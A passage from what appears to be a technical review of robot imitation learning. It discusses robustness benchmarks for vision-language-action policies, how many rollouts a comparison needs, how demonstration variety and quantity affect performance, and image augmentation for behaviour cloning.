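With speed included, the second policy had a slightly higher error on held-out demonstrations, so validation error was again misleading. An engineer can diagnose a single policy by comparing its error on the states it visits with its error on held-out demonstrations. A large gap indicates policy-induced shift. If the two errors are similar and the rollouts still fail, the mistakes may occur at the few moments that decide the outcome, such as when the gripper closes. On a real robot, an operator can label a few dozen images from failed rollouts, though the labels will be less precise, as they are in DAgger.

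The fifth test helps resolve the ambiguity left by the third. If a policy trained on exact positions succeeds from the moved starts, the problem is perception. If it also fails, better images alone will not help.

### Seven factors in simulation

Few laboratories can run all of this on hardware for every policy, so most published evidence comes from simulators. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, each changing one of seven factors. Two later sources give results for newer models on it. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models three times each in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, and the X-Era AI Lab Team (2026) reports results for its own model in *E0.5*. That model builds on a network pretrained to reconstruct 3D geometry, and it learns to predict the future shape of the scene together with its actions.

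| Factor | What changes | Kind of shift | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | Average of six models, 2026 | E0.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position or orientation of the outside camera | Sensing | 56.4% | 58.3% | 84.4% |
| Robot start | The arm's initial joint angles | Layout | 31.9% | 60.4% | 83.7% |
| Objects | Extra objects, or a moved target | Sensing or layout | 74.2% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
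| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | Sensing | 88.7% | 95.4% | 98.5% |
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | Sensing | 93.3% | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| Image noise | Blur and similar distortions | Sensing | 75.8% | 82.5% | 90.4% |
| Instruction | Wording | Sensing | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.0% |

Fei and colleagues found in 2025 that changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose reduced success the most. In a first round of tests, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the unchanged tasks, 15.8% with a changed camera and 6.6% with a changed starting pose. Changes to light and background mattered much less for most models that also had a wrist camera. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three such models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both views black, success was close to zero.

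The mild result for the object factor combines the effects of adding objects and moving the target. For several models, adding objects did little harm, but moving the target caused a large drop. Rewording the instructions also had little effect, because the models largely ignored them. When the instruction and the goal switched to a different object in the same scene, the models tended to carry on with the original task, and success fell almost to zero. A small drop can therefore mean either that a policy copes with a change or that it ignores the input.

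By autumn 2026 the scores were much higher, but the order of the factors had hardly changed. E0.5, trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, scored 88.78% overall, the highest of the eight models in its comparison. Its two weakest factors were still the robot's starting pose and the camera. The six models in IndustrialVLA-Bench averaged 60.35% on starting pose and 58.26% on camera.

Success on the unchanged tasks is a poor guide to how a policy handles any of these shifts. The six models scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on the unchanged tasks. Their ranking there had a correlation of −0.37 with their ranking under non-language changes, which with only six models shows no clear relation. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best score on unchanged tasks but averaged 73.9% under non-language changes. π0.5 had the lowest score on unchanged tasks and the highest average under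 those changes, 85.3%.

Comparisons across sources need some caution. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the overall score averages over all variants, each run once, so a factor with more variants counts for more. Evaluations of nominally the same model can also disagree badly. FastWAM scored 16.0% on camera changes in the E0.5 comparison and 44.7% in IndustrialVLA-Bench, which suggests that the trained weights or the set-up differed.

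A policy's score under layout shift also depends on the size of the changes. E0.5 scored 85.6% on the object factor, but on LIBERO-PRO, a harsher relative of the benchmark, it succeeded in 23.1% of attempts in the position category, and π0.5 in 20.9%.

### Faults that leave the image unchanged

LIBERO-Plus mostly alters the scene and its images, but the robot can also change, as when somebody remounts a camera, the calibration drifts or the gripper's pads wear down. LIBERO-RIG keeps the LIBERO tasks fixed and alters eleven properties of the hardware and its set-up, each at five severities. Cui and colleagues tested nine models in 881,500 episodes. For the eight that could run all the tasks, pooled success was 0.932 without changes, 0.914 at the lowest severity, 0.767 at the middle one and 0.509 at the highest.

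| Change at the middle severity | Directly alters the image? | Pooled success |
|---|---|---|
| Outside camera moved 20° around the scene, and nearer or farther | Yes | 0.448 |
| Outside camera turned 10° on its mount | Yes | 0.596 |
| Robot's base moved 5 cm and turned 10° | Yes | 0.692 |
| Commands rotated 10° by miscalibration | No | 0.752 |
| Camera's field of view 8° wider or narrower | Yes | 0.777 |
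| Control loop at 50 Hz instead of 20 Hz | No | 0.786 |
| Table 4 cm higher or lower | Yes | 0.846 |
| Gripper pads 15% larger or smaller | Barely | 0.846 |
| Wrist camera turned 4° and shifted 1 cm | Yes | 0.890 |
| Commands 20% too strong or too weak | No | 0.908 |
| 1 cm of noise in the reported arm position | No | 0.931 |

Training on varied images does not protect against faults that leave the image unchanged. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT after further training on LIBERO-Plus variations. Averaged over all severities, it scored 0.787 when the outside camera moved, compared with 0.590 for the original. With rotated commands, it scored 0.663 and the original 0.673. It also did no better than the original with a displaced wrist camera, a change its extra training had not included. A benchmark that changed only the outside camera would have made OFT-Plus look robust.

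The effect of rotated commands seems to depend on how a policy specifies its movements. If a 10° error turns a 20 cm movement, the gripper ends up about 3.5 cm from its target. A second command aimed at the same fixed target would reduce the error to about 6 mm. X-VLA outputs absolute positions, which allow this correction, and it scored 0.968 with rotated commands and 0.976 without rotation. The other models output relative movements, whose errors can accumulate. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data and the length of its action chunks.

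These faults are changes in control, so they fit none of the three kinds of observation shift. They can still look like policy-induced shift, because the first image is normal and the arm then drifts into positions that no demonstration contains. On a real robot, such a fault would cause failure in the first test and possibly a large error in the fourth. Replaying a demonstration helps to distinguish a control fault from policy-induced shift. In LIBERO-RIG, replayed human commands with an exact correction for the rotation succeeded about as often as ordinary replays, which shows that the tasks were still possible.

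A similar approach can separate the possible causes of a failure. At 5 Hz, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 10% of its normal success. It may have had too few decisions to finish the task, or it may have moved for too long between observations. Giving it four times as much simulated time raised the figure to 21%. Restoring the usual interval between observations raised it to 80%, so most of the loss came from moving without new images.

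### Noise in images and in the robot's own readings

In LIBERO-RIG, noise in the arm position reported to the policy had almost no effect. Two of the eight models were trivially robust because they never pass the reading to the network, and others receive it but hardly use it. Cui and colleagues also fed noise to the controller that moves the arm, which had a large effect. With 2 cm of noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts when only the policy received the false reading and in 47% when the controller did.

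*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It applied 22 disturbances at three strengths to seven models, and noise in the gripper's reported pose was the second most damaging, after blocking part of the camera image. On average, models kept 39% of their normal success. But π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of attempts with no readings of its own body, and in only 31% with the strongest pose noise. A model that works without the readings is unlikely to fail merely because they are inaccurate. The noise probably disturbed the arm's real movement too, which would reconcile the two benchmarks.

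The disturbances to the images show why the strength of a change matters.

| π0.5 in LIBERO-MOR (97% without disturbance) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 74.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| JPEG compression | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 72.5% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Motion blur | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| Camera moved and turned | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |

Some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs probably accounts for part of π0.5's drop in success. JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, but success was 22.5 points lower than in the undisturbed runs. Almost every other mild disturbance lowered success by a similar amount, and adding more irrelevant objects *raised* it from 75.5% to 93%. The trend from mild to strong settings is therefore better evidence than the drop from 97%, and it shows that blur severely reduces this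 policy's success while pixel noise hardly affects it. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 65% at all three strengths of motion blur, so not all VLAs share this weakness.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Simulated benchmarks can include hundreds of thousands of episodes, but tests on real robots often use ten per condition. If a policy succeeds in five of ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 19% to 81%, so it could fail most of the time or succeed most of the time.

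Comparing two conditions is even harder. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80% in the original light and 60% in new light. With ten rollouts in each, the policy has a 22% chance of succeeding at least as often in the new light. If it succeeds eight times in the original light, a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) detects a difference only if the policy succeeds at most twice in the new light.

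For success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of rollouts needed in each condition is

n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z_α = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z_β = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a drop from 80% to 60%, this comes to 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or 79 rollouts per condition.

| True change in success | Rollouts per condition |
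|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 20 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 95% to 90% | 432 |

If each rollout takes two minutes, including resetting the scene, detecting the drop in success rate from 80% to 60% takes more than five hours. Using the same starting positions in both conditions can shorten the test. If the new light turns 25% of the starts from success to failure and 5% from failure to success, about 57 matched pairs of rollouts are enough.

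Ten real-robot trials per task can reliably reveal only large differences between policies, as the results for E0.5 show. On one robot, under the harder conditions, E0.5 succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts across three tasks and π0.5 in 19, which is no evidence of a difference. On the other robot, E0.5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at clearing up trash that included unfamiliar items, and π0.5 in 2 of 10. A difference that large is unlikely by chance, but it is the most striking of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than it would be if it were the only one.

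Episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so repeating a few tasks adds less information than running the same number of independent episodes. At the middle severity, LIBERO-RIG pooled 168,000 episodes. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.769. When Cui and colleagues accounted for the correlation within tasks, the interval widened to between 0.742 and 0.789, which is about the precision of 1,200 independent episodes. An engineer who cares about a single task can repeat it many times, but a claim about manipulation in general needs more tasks.

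A claim that a change is harmless also needs positive evidence, since a small experiment can easily miss a real drop. Cui and colleagues set the largest acceptable loss at 5% of normal success and found that the whole confidence interval lay within that margin only at the mildest severity.

### What simulated changes leave out

The designers of a benchmark choose how large each change is and how much it counts toward the overall score. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their mild levels match the drift real robots undergo. A policy that scores 88% overall may therefore not succeed 88% of the time in a particular workshop. The scores for individual factors are more useful, especially if the engineer knows which factors will vary there.

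Most of these tests also change one thing at a time, whereas moving a robot to another room may change the light, the background and the camera together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per combination. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction has the same sign as

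s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁.

The measure is zero if the effects of the two changes multiply. For example, if one change preserves 60% of normal success and the other preserves 80%, both together should preserve 48%. The measure was consistently negative, so the combined changes reduced success more than multiplying their separate effects would predict.

The benchmarks omit some difficulties altogether. Objects in LIBERO do not move until something touches them, so reacting late does a policy little harm. The benchmarks record whether an attempt succeeded, but not how hard the arm hit the table. Simulated faults can also be simpler than real ones. A real fault in a joint sensor would give both the policy and the controller wrong readings, as Cui and colleagues point out, so their test of the reported position alone understates the danger.

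Tests on real robots include these difficulties but make causes harder to separate. In one of the harder E0.5 tasks, a humanoid robot had to pack unfamiliar chargers, some with cables that were thinner or made of a different material. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, compared with 10 of 10 for familiar chargers. A new cable looks different to the camera and bends differently in the gripper, so the drop could come from a sensing shift, a change in the physics, or both.

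## What more demonstrations in more places achieve

The most direct response to a failed test is to record more demonstrations. How much they help depends on what they contain, and some failures would remain no matter how many were recorded.

### What unlimited demonstrations could do

The error bounds of Spencer and colleagues, described earlier, assume infinite data. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, based on whether the policy class (the set of all functions the network can represent with some setting of its weights) contains the expert, and whether the expert sometimes visits every state that the policy reaches.

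| Regime | Does the policy class contain the expert? | Does the expert visit the policy's states? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | None |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least 1/C times as often as the policy | At most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to T²ε |

In the easy regime, the policy makes no errors on the expert's states, so it never leaves them. It doesn't matter that the operator never tipped over a mug, because the policy won't tip one over either.

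In the Goldilocks regime, some error rate ε remains no matter how many demonstrations there are. Suppose the task takes 100 steps, ε is 1%, and a wrong action adds at most u = 2 wrong steps to the total if the operator takes over afterwards. If the policy meets tilted mugs 10 times as often as the operator did, and no other state's frequency rises by a larger factor, then C is 10. The bound TCuε is then 20 wrong steps, compared with 100 for T²ε. Another thousand ordinary demonstrations would change neither C nor the part of ε that comes from the network's limits. An operator who sometimes tipped the mug on purpose and then recovered would lower C.

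Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. On a walker task, one of the easy simulated benchmarks, a policy cloned from 25 expert trajectories scored 5,349, compared with 5,496 for the expert.

Nobody has infinite data, so a bound for a finite number of demonstrations is more useful. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove one that does not contain the number of steps at all. If n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward for an episode and |Π| the number of policies in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

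reward lost relative to the expert ≤ (8R/n) ln(2|Π|/δ).

The bound requires the policy class to contain the expert, the expert to be deterministic, and training to minimise the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | o). R must also not depend on the task's length, and the policy must use the same weights at every step, since |Π| would otherwise grow with the number of steps.

In the mug task, suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the class contains a million policies and δ is 5%, the bound is about 140/n. With 1,400 demonstrations, the policy's success rate is at most 10 percentage points below the operator's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 1,000. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so this example shows how the bound behaves but doesn't indicate how many demonstrations to collect.

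The result is compatible with the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell proved, because the two analyses start from different quantities. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, so the chance of at least one error rises with the number of steps. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. Until the first departure, the policy and the expert visit the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. Training on the expert's recordings can therefore limit that chance. An episode without a departure earns the expert's reward, and any other episode loses at most R.

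Without these conditions, the loss can depend on length again or shrink more slowly as demonstrations are added. If there is a reward at every step, R grows with the number of steps, and so does the loss. If the expert's actions are partly random, the worst-case loss shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If the policy class does not contain the expert, a remaining error of ε per step can cause a loss of RTε, which is again quadratic in the number of steps when every step has a reward. The last two problems are likely with real robots, because human operators vary their movements and can see things that the cameras miss.

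Foster and colleagues trained policies to control a simulated walker and to play an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss. They gave each policy the same network design as its expert, which ensured that the policy class contained the expert. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the loss grew.

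Both analyses address policy-induced shift and assume that the sensors and starting positions stay the same between training and deployment. Even infinitely many demonstrations recorded under the same lamp would include no image of the table in sunlight.

### Variety against repetition

Lin and colleagues' *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is the largest controlled study of what demonstrations should contain. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a real robot. They recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they could work in many places without moving a robot. One task was to grasp a bottle, tilt it over a mug as if pouring, and put it on a coaster. The other was to pick up a computer mouse and place it on its pad.

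For each task, the researchers recorded demonstrations with 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and a different object in each of 32 places. They aimed for 120 demonstrations per object or place, of which roughly 90% or more were usable. From each collection they trained 21 policies on subsets of different sizes and tested them with unfamiliar objects, in unfamiliar places, or both. The testers did not know which policy was running. They gave up to three points for each stage of the task, and a policy's score is the share of the possible points it earned.

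The table below uses published scores to compare variety and repetition directly. The first four rows each use about 450 demonstrations, and the last uses about 3,600.

| Places, each with its own objects | Demonstrations per place | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | About 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | About 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | About 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
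| 32 | About 110 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many places raised the mouse score by 0.46. Recording eight times as many demonstrations in the same 32 places then added only 0.07. For pouring, the corresponding gains were 0.18 and 0.11. Adding places therefore helped more than adding demonstrations in both tasks, but the difference was much larger for the mouse task.

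Collecting more demonstrations in the same places eventually stops improving performance. With 8, 16 and 32 places, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or about 50 per place. In a larger collection with 16 places and four sets of objects in each, going from 800 to 6,400 demonstrations changed the mouse score from 0.66 to 0.63 and the pouring score from 0.78 to 0.73. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend about 50 demonstrations per place for tasks of this difficulty, and expect more dexterous tasks to need more.

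New places were harder than new objects. Policies trained with eight objects scored at least 0.8 on both tasks with unfamiliar objects, but those trained in eight places scored only 0.69 on pouring and 0.60 on the mouse task in unfamiliar places. Adding more objects to each place helped when there were few places, but made little difference once there were 16 places.

The researchers tested the recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts. With 40 attempts per task, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% rate is roughly 77% to 96%, even if all attempts are treated as independent. In two of the eight places, the robot folded the towel in only 60% of attempts.

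When every place has its own object, the data resemble the fragmented data that Xing and colleagues found to encourage shortcuts. The risk was lower here because each policy had only one task and the objects could lie almost anywhere within reach, so the background did not indicate where to move the gripper.

Besides varied demonstrations, the policies needed a pretrained vision network, DINOv2, with all of its weights adjusted during training. With half of the demonstrations from 32 places, this setup scored 0.90 on the pouring task. The same network scored 0.03 without pretraining, because 32 places are far too few to train a large vision network from scratch. It scored 0.00 when its pretrained weights were frozen, and a smaller pretrained version scored 0.66.

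### Diminishing returns

Lin and colleagues summarise the effect of variety as a power law. If k is the number of training places, each with its own objects, the distance from a perfect score is approximately

1 − score = βk^(−α).

Fitting this to their six mouse scores gives β ≈ 1.26 and α ≈ 0.68. Doubling the number of places then reduces the remaining gap by about 38%, and halving the gap takes 2.8 times as many places.

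| Target score | Places needed | Demonstrations, at 50 per place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15 | 750 |
| 0.90 | 41 | 2,050 |
| 0.95 | 113 | 5,650 |
| 0.99 | 1,191 | 59,550 |

Going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 26 more places, but going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than a thousand. The figure of more than a thousand is a prediction that the paper does not test.

The estimate of 1,191 may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the gap shrank by 62% between 16 and 32 places, compared with the fitted 38%. At 32 places the measured gap was 0.08, while the curve predicts 0.12. The estimate may be too low because the formula assumes that enough variety would eventually remove every error. If a gripper sometimes drops a smooth mouse, some error would remain however many kitchens were added. Lin and colleagues considered including a minimum error in the formula, but six data points were too few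 to estimate it.

The scores also include partial credit for grasping the mouse, even if the policy then misses the pad, so a score of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of attempts succeed.

### Homes, skills and operators

The same question arises for large pretrained policies, whose training data already covers many scenes before anyone records the task at hand. Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *π0.5* with mobile robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms. They trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and chose the amount of training so that each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples. The tests, which included putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, took place in mock homes absent from the training data.

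Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. As a control, the researchers trained another version on data from the test homes. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well, so for these tasks the variety of locations largely made up for the lack of data from the test homes. With more locations, the robot also got better at picking up the object named in an instruction, and it improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar ones.

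The data from the 104 locations was only part of the training recipe, which also included data from other robots, labels for the steps of a task, and images and text from the web. Without these additions, the model performed much worse, even when it was trained on the test homes. In separate comparisons, leaving out the data from other robots made the model worse at both household tasks and following instructions. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it made the model worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object.

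*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of variety matter during pretraining. The researchers pretrained each policy on one of three equally large samples from AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings from one type of robot. Every policy then received the same further training on four test tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich.

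| How they chose 10% of the data | What it limited | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of the scenes | Variety of scenes | 0.33 |
| The tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests | Variety of skills | 0.36 |
| A random tenth of the recordings of every task | Neither | 0.46 |

The third sample did best, although 59% of its recordings involved the skills in the tests, compared with 71% for the second sample. Picking the data that looks most relevant can therefore be worse than keeping a broad mixture. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills when conditions change, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.36 is too small to establish that by itself.

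They found that other kinds of variety were unnecessary or harmful. A policy pretrained on a single type of robot adapted well to other robots, and improved faster with further training than one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which included the test robot. So pretraining on many robots is not always required, although the two datasets also differ in quality. Differences between operators, especially in speed, could make learning harder. When two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the same image is paired with two different next actions. Removing the variation in speed while keeping the variation in path improved performance by 15%, about as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. Foster and colleagues' bound for experts who act partly at random suggests a similar effect, because unpredictable actions slow learning even when all of them would complete the task.

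### When more of the same still helps

Repeated demonstrations in the same places help until the policy has learned the task there. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how long that takes on a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones.

Four policies learned from the same sets of demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no previous robot training. ACT predicts a chunk of 100 actions at once, and Diffusion Policy produces a chunk by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The other two, the compact SmolVLA and π0.5, were pretrained VLAs. Cowling tested each policy on ten fixed arrangements of the balls, all within the area the demonstrations covered.

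| Successes | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 100 doubled ACT's successes. Joint and camera recordings show that with 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed the gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and delivered nearly every ball it carried.

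This is consistent with the plateau that Lin and colleagues found at 50 demonstrations per place. Their policies could learn the common parts of the task from all the places together, while ACT had only one table to learn from. The balls also started in new random positions each time, so the extra demonstrations added missing layouts as well as more examples of grasping.

π0.5's plateau may mean that its training was too short for the larger datasets. Cowling trained each policy for a fixed number of steps regardless of how many demonstrations it had, so π0.5 went through its data about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200. ACT did better with 100 or more demonstrations, but the difference could be due to chance.

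More data does not correct a fault that every recording shares. Each demonstration that Cowling used began with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to stay still in the starting position. When trained on the original recordings, it failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts, including 18 of 20 with 200 demonstrations. After Cowling cut out the pauses and retrained the policy without new demonstrations, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. Cutting the pauses helped far more than adding recordings had.

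For π0.5, the choice of which weights to train also mattered more than the amount of data. The version in the table, which retrained the whole part of the network that produces actions, succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts across all dataset sizes. Training only small additions to the existing weights succeeded in 4 of 110. Cowling found signs that a higher learning rate would have helped, so this second result shows that one set of training settings failed, not that the method always does. An engineer who saw only that result might have spent weeks collecting unnecessary demonstrations.

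In a factory, the light and the parts may hardly vary, and the main difficulty is precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation to measure how precision affects the number of demonstrations needed. In one task, a robot had to insert a square peg into a hole. With 10 mm of clearance, doubling the number of demonstrations reduced failures by about 39%. With 4 mm, it reduced them by about 12%, and at that rate halving the failures would take 38 times as many demonstrations.

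For a fixed success rate, they describe the number of demonstrations N as

log N = m/(P − c) + b,

where P is the clearance, m and b are fitted constants, and c is the smallest clearance the whole system can handle. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. Tightening the clearance from 7 to 4 mm raises log N 4.6 times as much as tightening it from 10 to 7 mm. If the first reduction from 10 to 7 mm doubled the number of demonstrations needed, the next 3 mm would multiply it by about 25.

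The limit c depends on the equipment and the expert. Adding a wrist camera or using a more effective expert lowered it, which no number of demonstrations from the original set-up could do. Xu and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of clearance and dataset size, and extrapolated some values of N, so the exact formula is less certain than the steep rise in the number of demonstrations needed.

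### The case for scale

Unlike targeted remedies, large and varied datasets don't require anyone to list in advance what might change. A hundred homes differ in their lamps, worktops, cupboard handles and clutter, and these differences occur together as they would in deployment. An engineer who plans for new lighting may forget about reflections on steel sinks, but some of the hundred homes will have them.

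Pretraining can also spread the work of collecting demonstrations over many tasks, so that each new task needs fewer. With 12 demonstrations of the ball task, π0.5 succeeded 16 times in 40 and ACT once. Someone who wants a robot to do twenty small jobs may find it much easier to record 25 demonstrations of each than 100. π0.5's advantage over ACT had disappeared by 100 demonstrations in Cowling's study, but the study covered only one task and used a short training schedule for π0.5.

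Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, argues for large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. The two stages address different shifts described earlier. Varied demonstrations give the policy a reasonable first attempt in many scenes. Reinforcement learning then lets the policy learn from the results of its own actions in states that no operator visited, without an expert to label each one. It needs a reward, a safe way to fail and enough successful attempts to learn from. Practice in a single laboratory would also, like DAgger, cover only that laboratory's lighting.

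The main objection to collecting more demonstrations is the labour it takes. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), DROID took 50 people 12 months to collect and yielded 350 hours of robot data from 564 scenes. Hand-held grippers reduce this labour, as the afternoon of towels and chargers shows. Recording video of people at work takes even less. Amirian and colleagues, who work for a data company, released 10,124 hours of such video from more than 15,000 settings. But the video contains no robot commands, so a policy cannot learn from it by ordinary behaviour cloning.

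### Factors that no demonstration varied

When demonstrations come from many places, it is easy to miss a feature that stayed the same in all of them. In the pouring task, Lin and colleagues always put the red coaster about 10 cm to the right of the mug. A policy that ignored the coaster and moved the bottle 10 cm to the right of the mug could have scored as well as one that located the coaster. Nothing in the results suggests that the policies did this, but the tests could not have detected it, and adding 32 more kitchens with the coaster in the same relative position would not change that.

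The robot's camera was also mounted on its gripper throughout the study. Its success in unfamiliar rooms is good evidence that the policy works with new backgrounds and lighting, but doesn't show what would happen if someone bumped a camera on a stand.

Starting positions also need deliberate variation. Lin and colleagues advise collectors to begin each demonstration with the gripper at a different height and angle, and report that the policy otherwise works only from certain positions. An operator who returns the gripper to the same comfortable position before every recording can cause this problem even when recording in many rooms.

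A policy does not always fail when a factor that was constant in the demonstrations changes at test time. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux and ran the main tests in roughly half that light. ACT, trained on 100 demonstrations, succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts. Diffusion Policy, trained on the recordings with pauses, started moving in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and 16 of 50 in bright light. Both learned from the same recordings, so the recordings alone did not determine how a policy would respond to dimmer light.

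An engineer can reduce this risk by listing what stayed constant across the demonstrations and deciding which of these might change. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical, since five factors with four settings each have 1,024 combinations, and 50 demonstrations of each would total 51,200. Varying all five factors at random between demonstrations takes far fewer recordings and prevents any one factor from predicting another, but the policy must still handle combinations it has not seen.

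## Adding visual variety by editing recorded images

Visual augmentation can add variety without new demonstrations by altering the recorded images during training while keeping the recorded actions. In the earlier example, the mug was always on the left against background A and always on the right against background B. Swapping the backgrounds in copies of the recordings adds the two missing combinations, with the mug on the left against B and on the right against A.

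### What an edit must leave unchanged

Let e be a random edit, such as a new background from a library. Training then minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ E_e[log π_θ(a_i | e(o_i))].

The operator chose a_i for the original image, so the edit must not change which action is right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, write this assumption as

π*(x_task, x_scen) = π*(x_task, x_scen′),

where π* is the ideal expert, x_task the part of the observation that matters for the task, and x_scen the rest of the scene. In the earlier formulas, such edits widen p_train(o | s) but leave d_expert(s) as it was.

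An edit that hides the mug breaks the assumption, because the label still specifies where the gripper should close but the image no longer shows the mug there. This can happen when software draws a faulty mask, the outline that separates the robot and the task objects from the background. Wang and colleagues warn that policies trained on such images can learn to grasp at empty space.

Whether a recorded command stays correct after an edit that moves the camera depends on where the camera is mounted and which coordinates the command uses. If the camera stands beside the table and commands use the robot's own coordinates, the same command works from any viewpoint. If commands use the camera's coordinates, they have to turn with the camera. For example, if the recorded command moves the gripper 10 cm to the camera's right to reach the mug, and the edit turns the view by 30° about the vertical,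 the unchanged command leaves the gripper about 5 cm from the mug. With a camera on the wrist, a new viewpoint puts the gripper in a different place, so the path to the mug changes too.

### Crops, colours and overlays

The simplest edits need no knowledge of the scene. A random crop cuts out a slightly smaller window and enlarges it to the original size. Colour jitter changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole image. An overlay blends the recorded image x with an unrelated picture x₀:

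x* = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x₀.

M sets how much of the recording remains at each pixel. A random overlay can set M to 0.5 at every pixel. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead take M from the policy's saliency map, which measures how strongly each pixel influences the image encoder's features. Their method, RoboSaGA, caps M at 0.8, so the overlay slightly alters even the most influential pixels.

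The experiments compared these edits on three types of policy and four simulated tasks. The table gives the drop in success rate, relative to a policy trained with random crops and tested in the original scene.

| Change in the test | Crops only | Crops and colour jitter | Crops and random overlay | Crops and saliency-guided overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity and colour of the light | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
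| Light and shadows | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Extra objects | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Colour jitter dealt with simple changes in lighting but not with shadows, probably because it alters the whole image in the same way, whereas a shadow darkens one part of the table and adds an edge. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of colour jitter, because the researchers introduced it only in a short period of further training.

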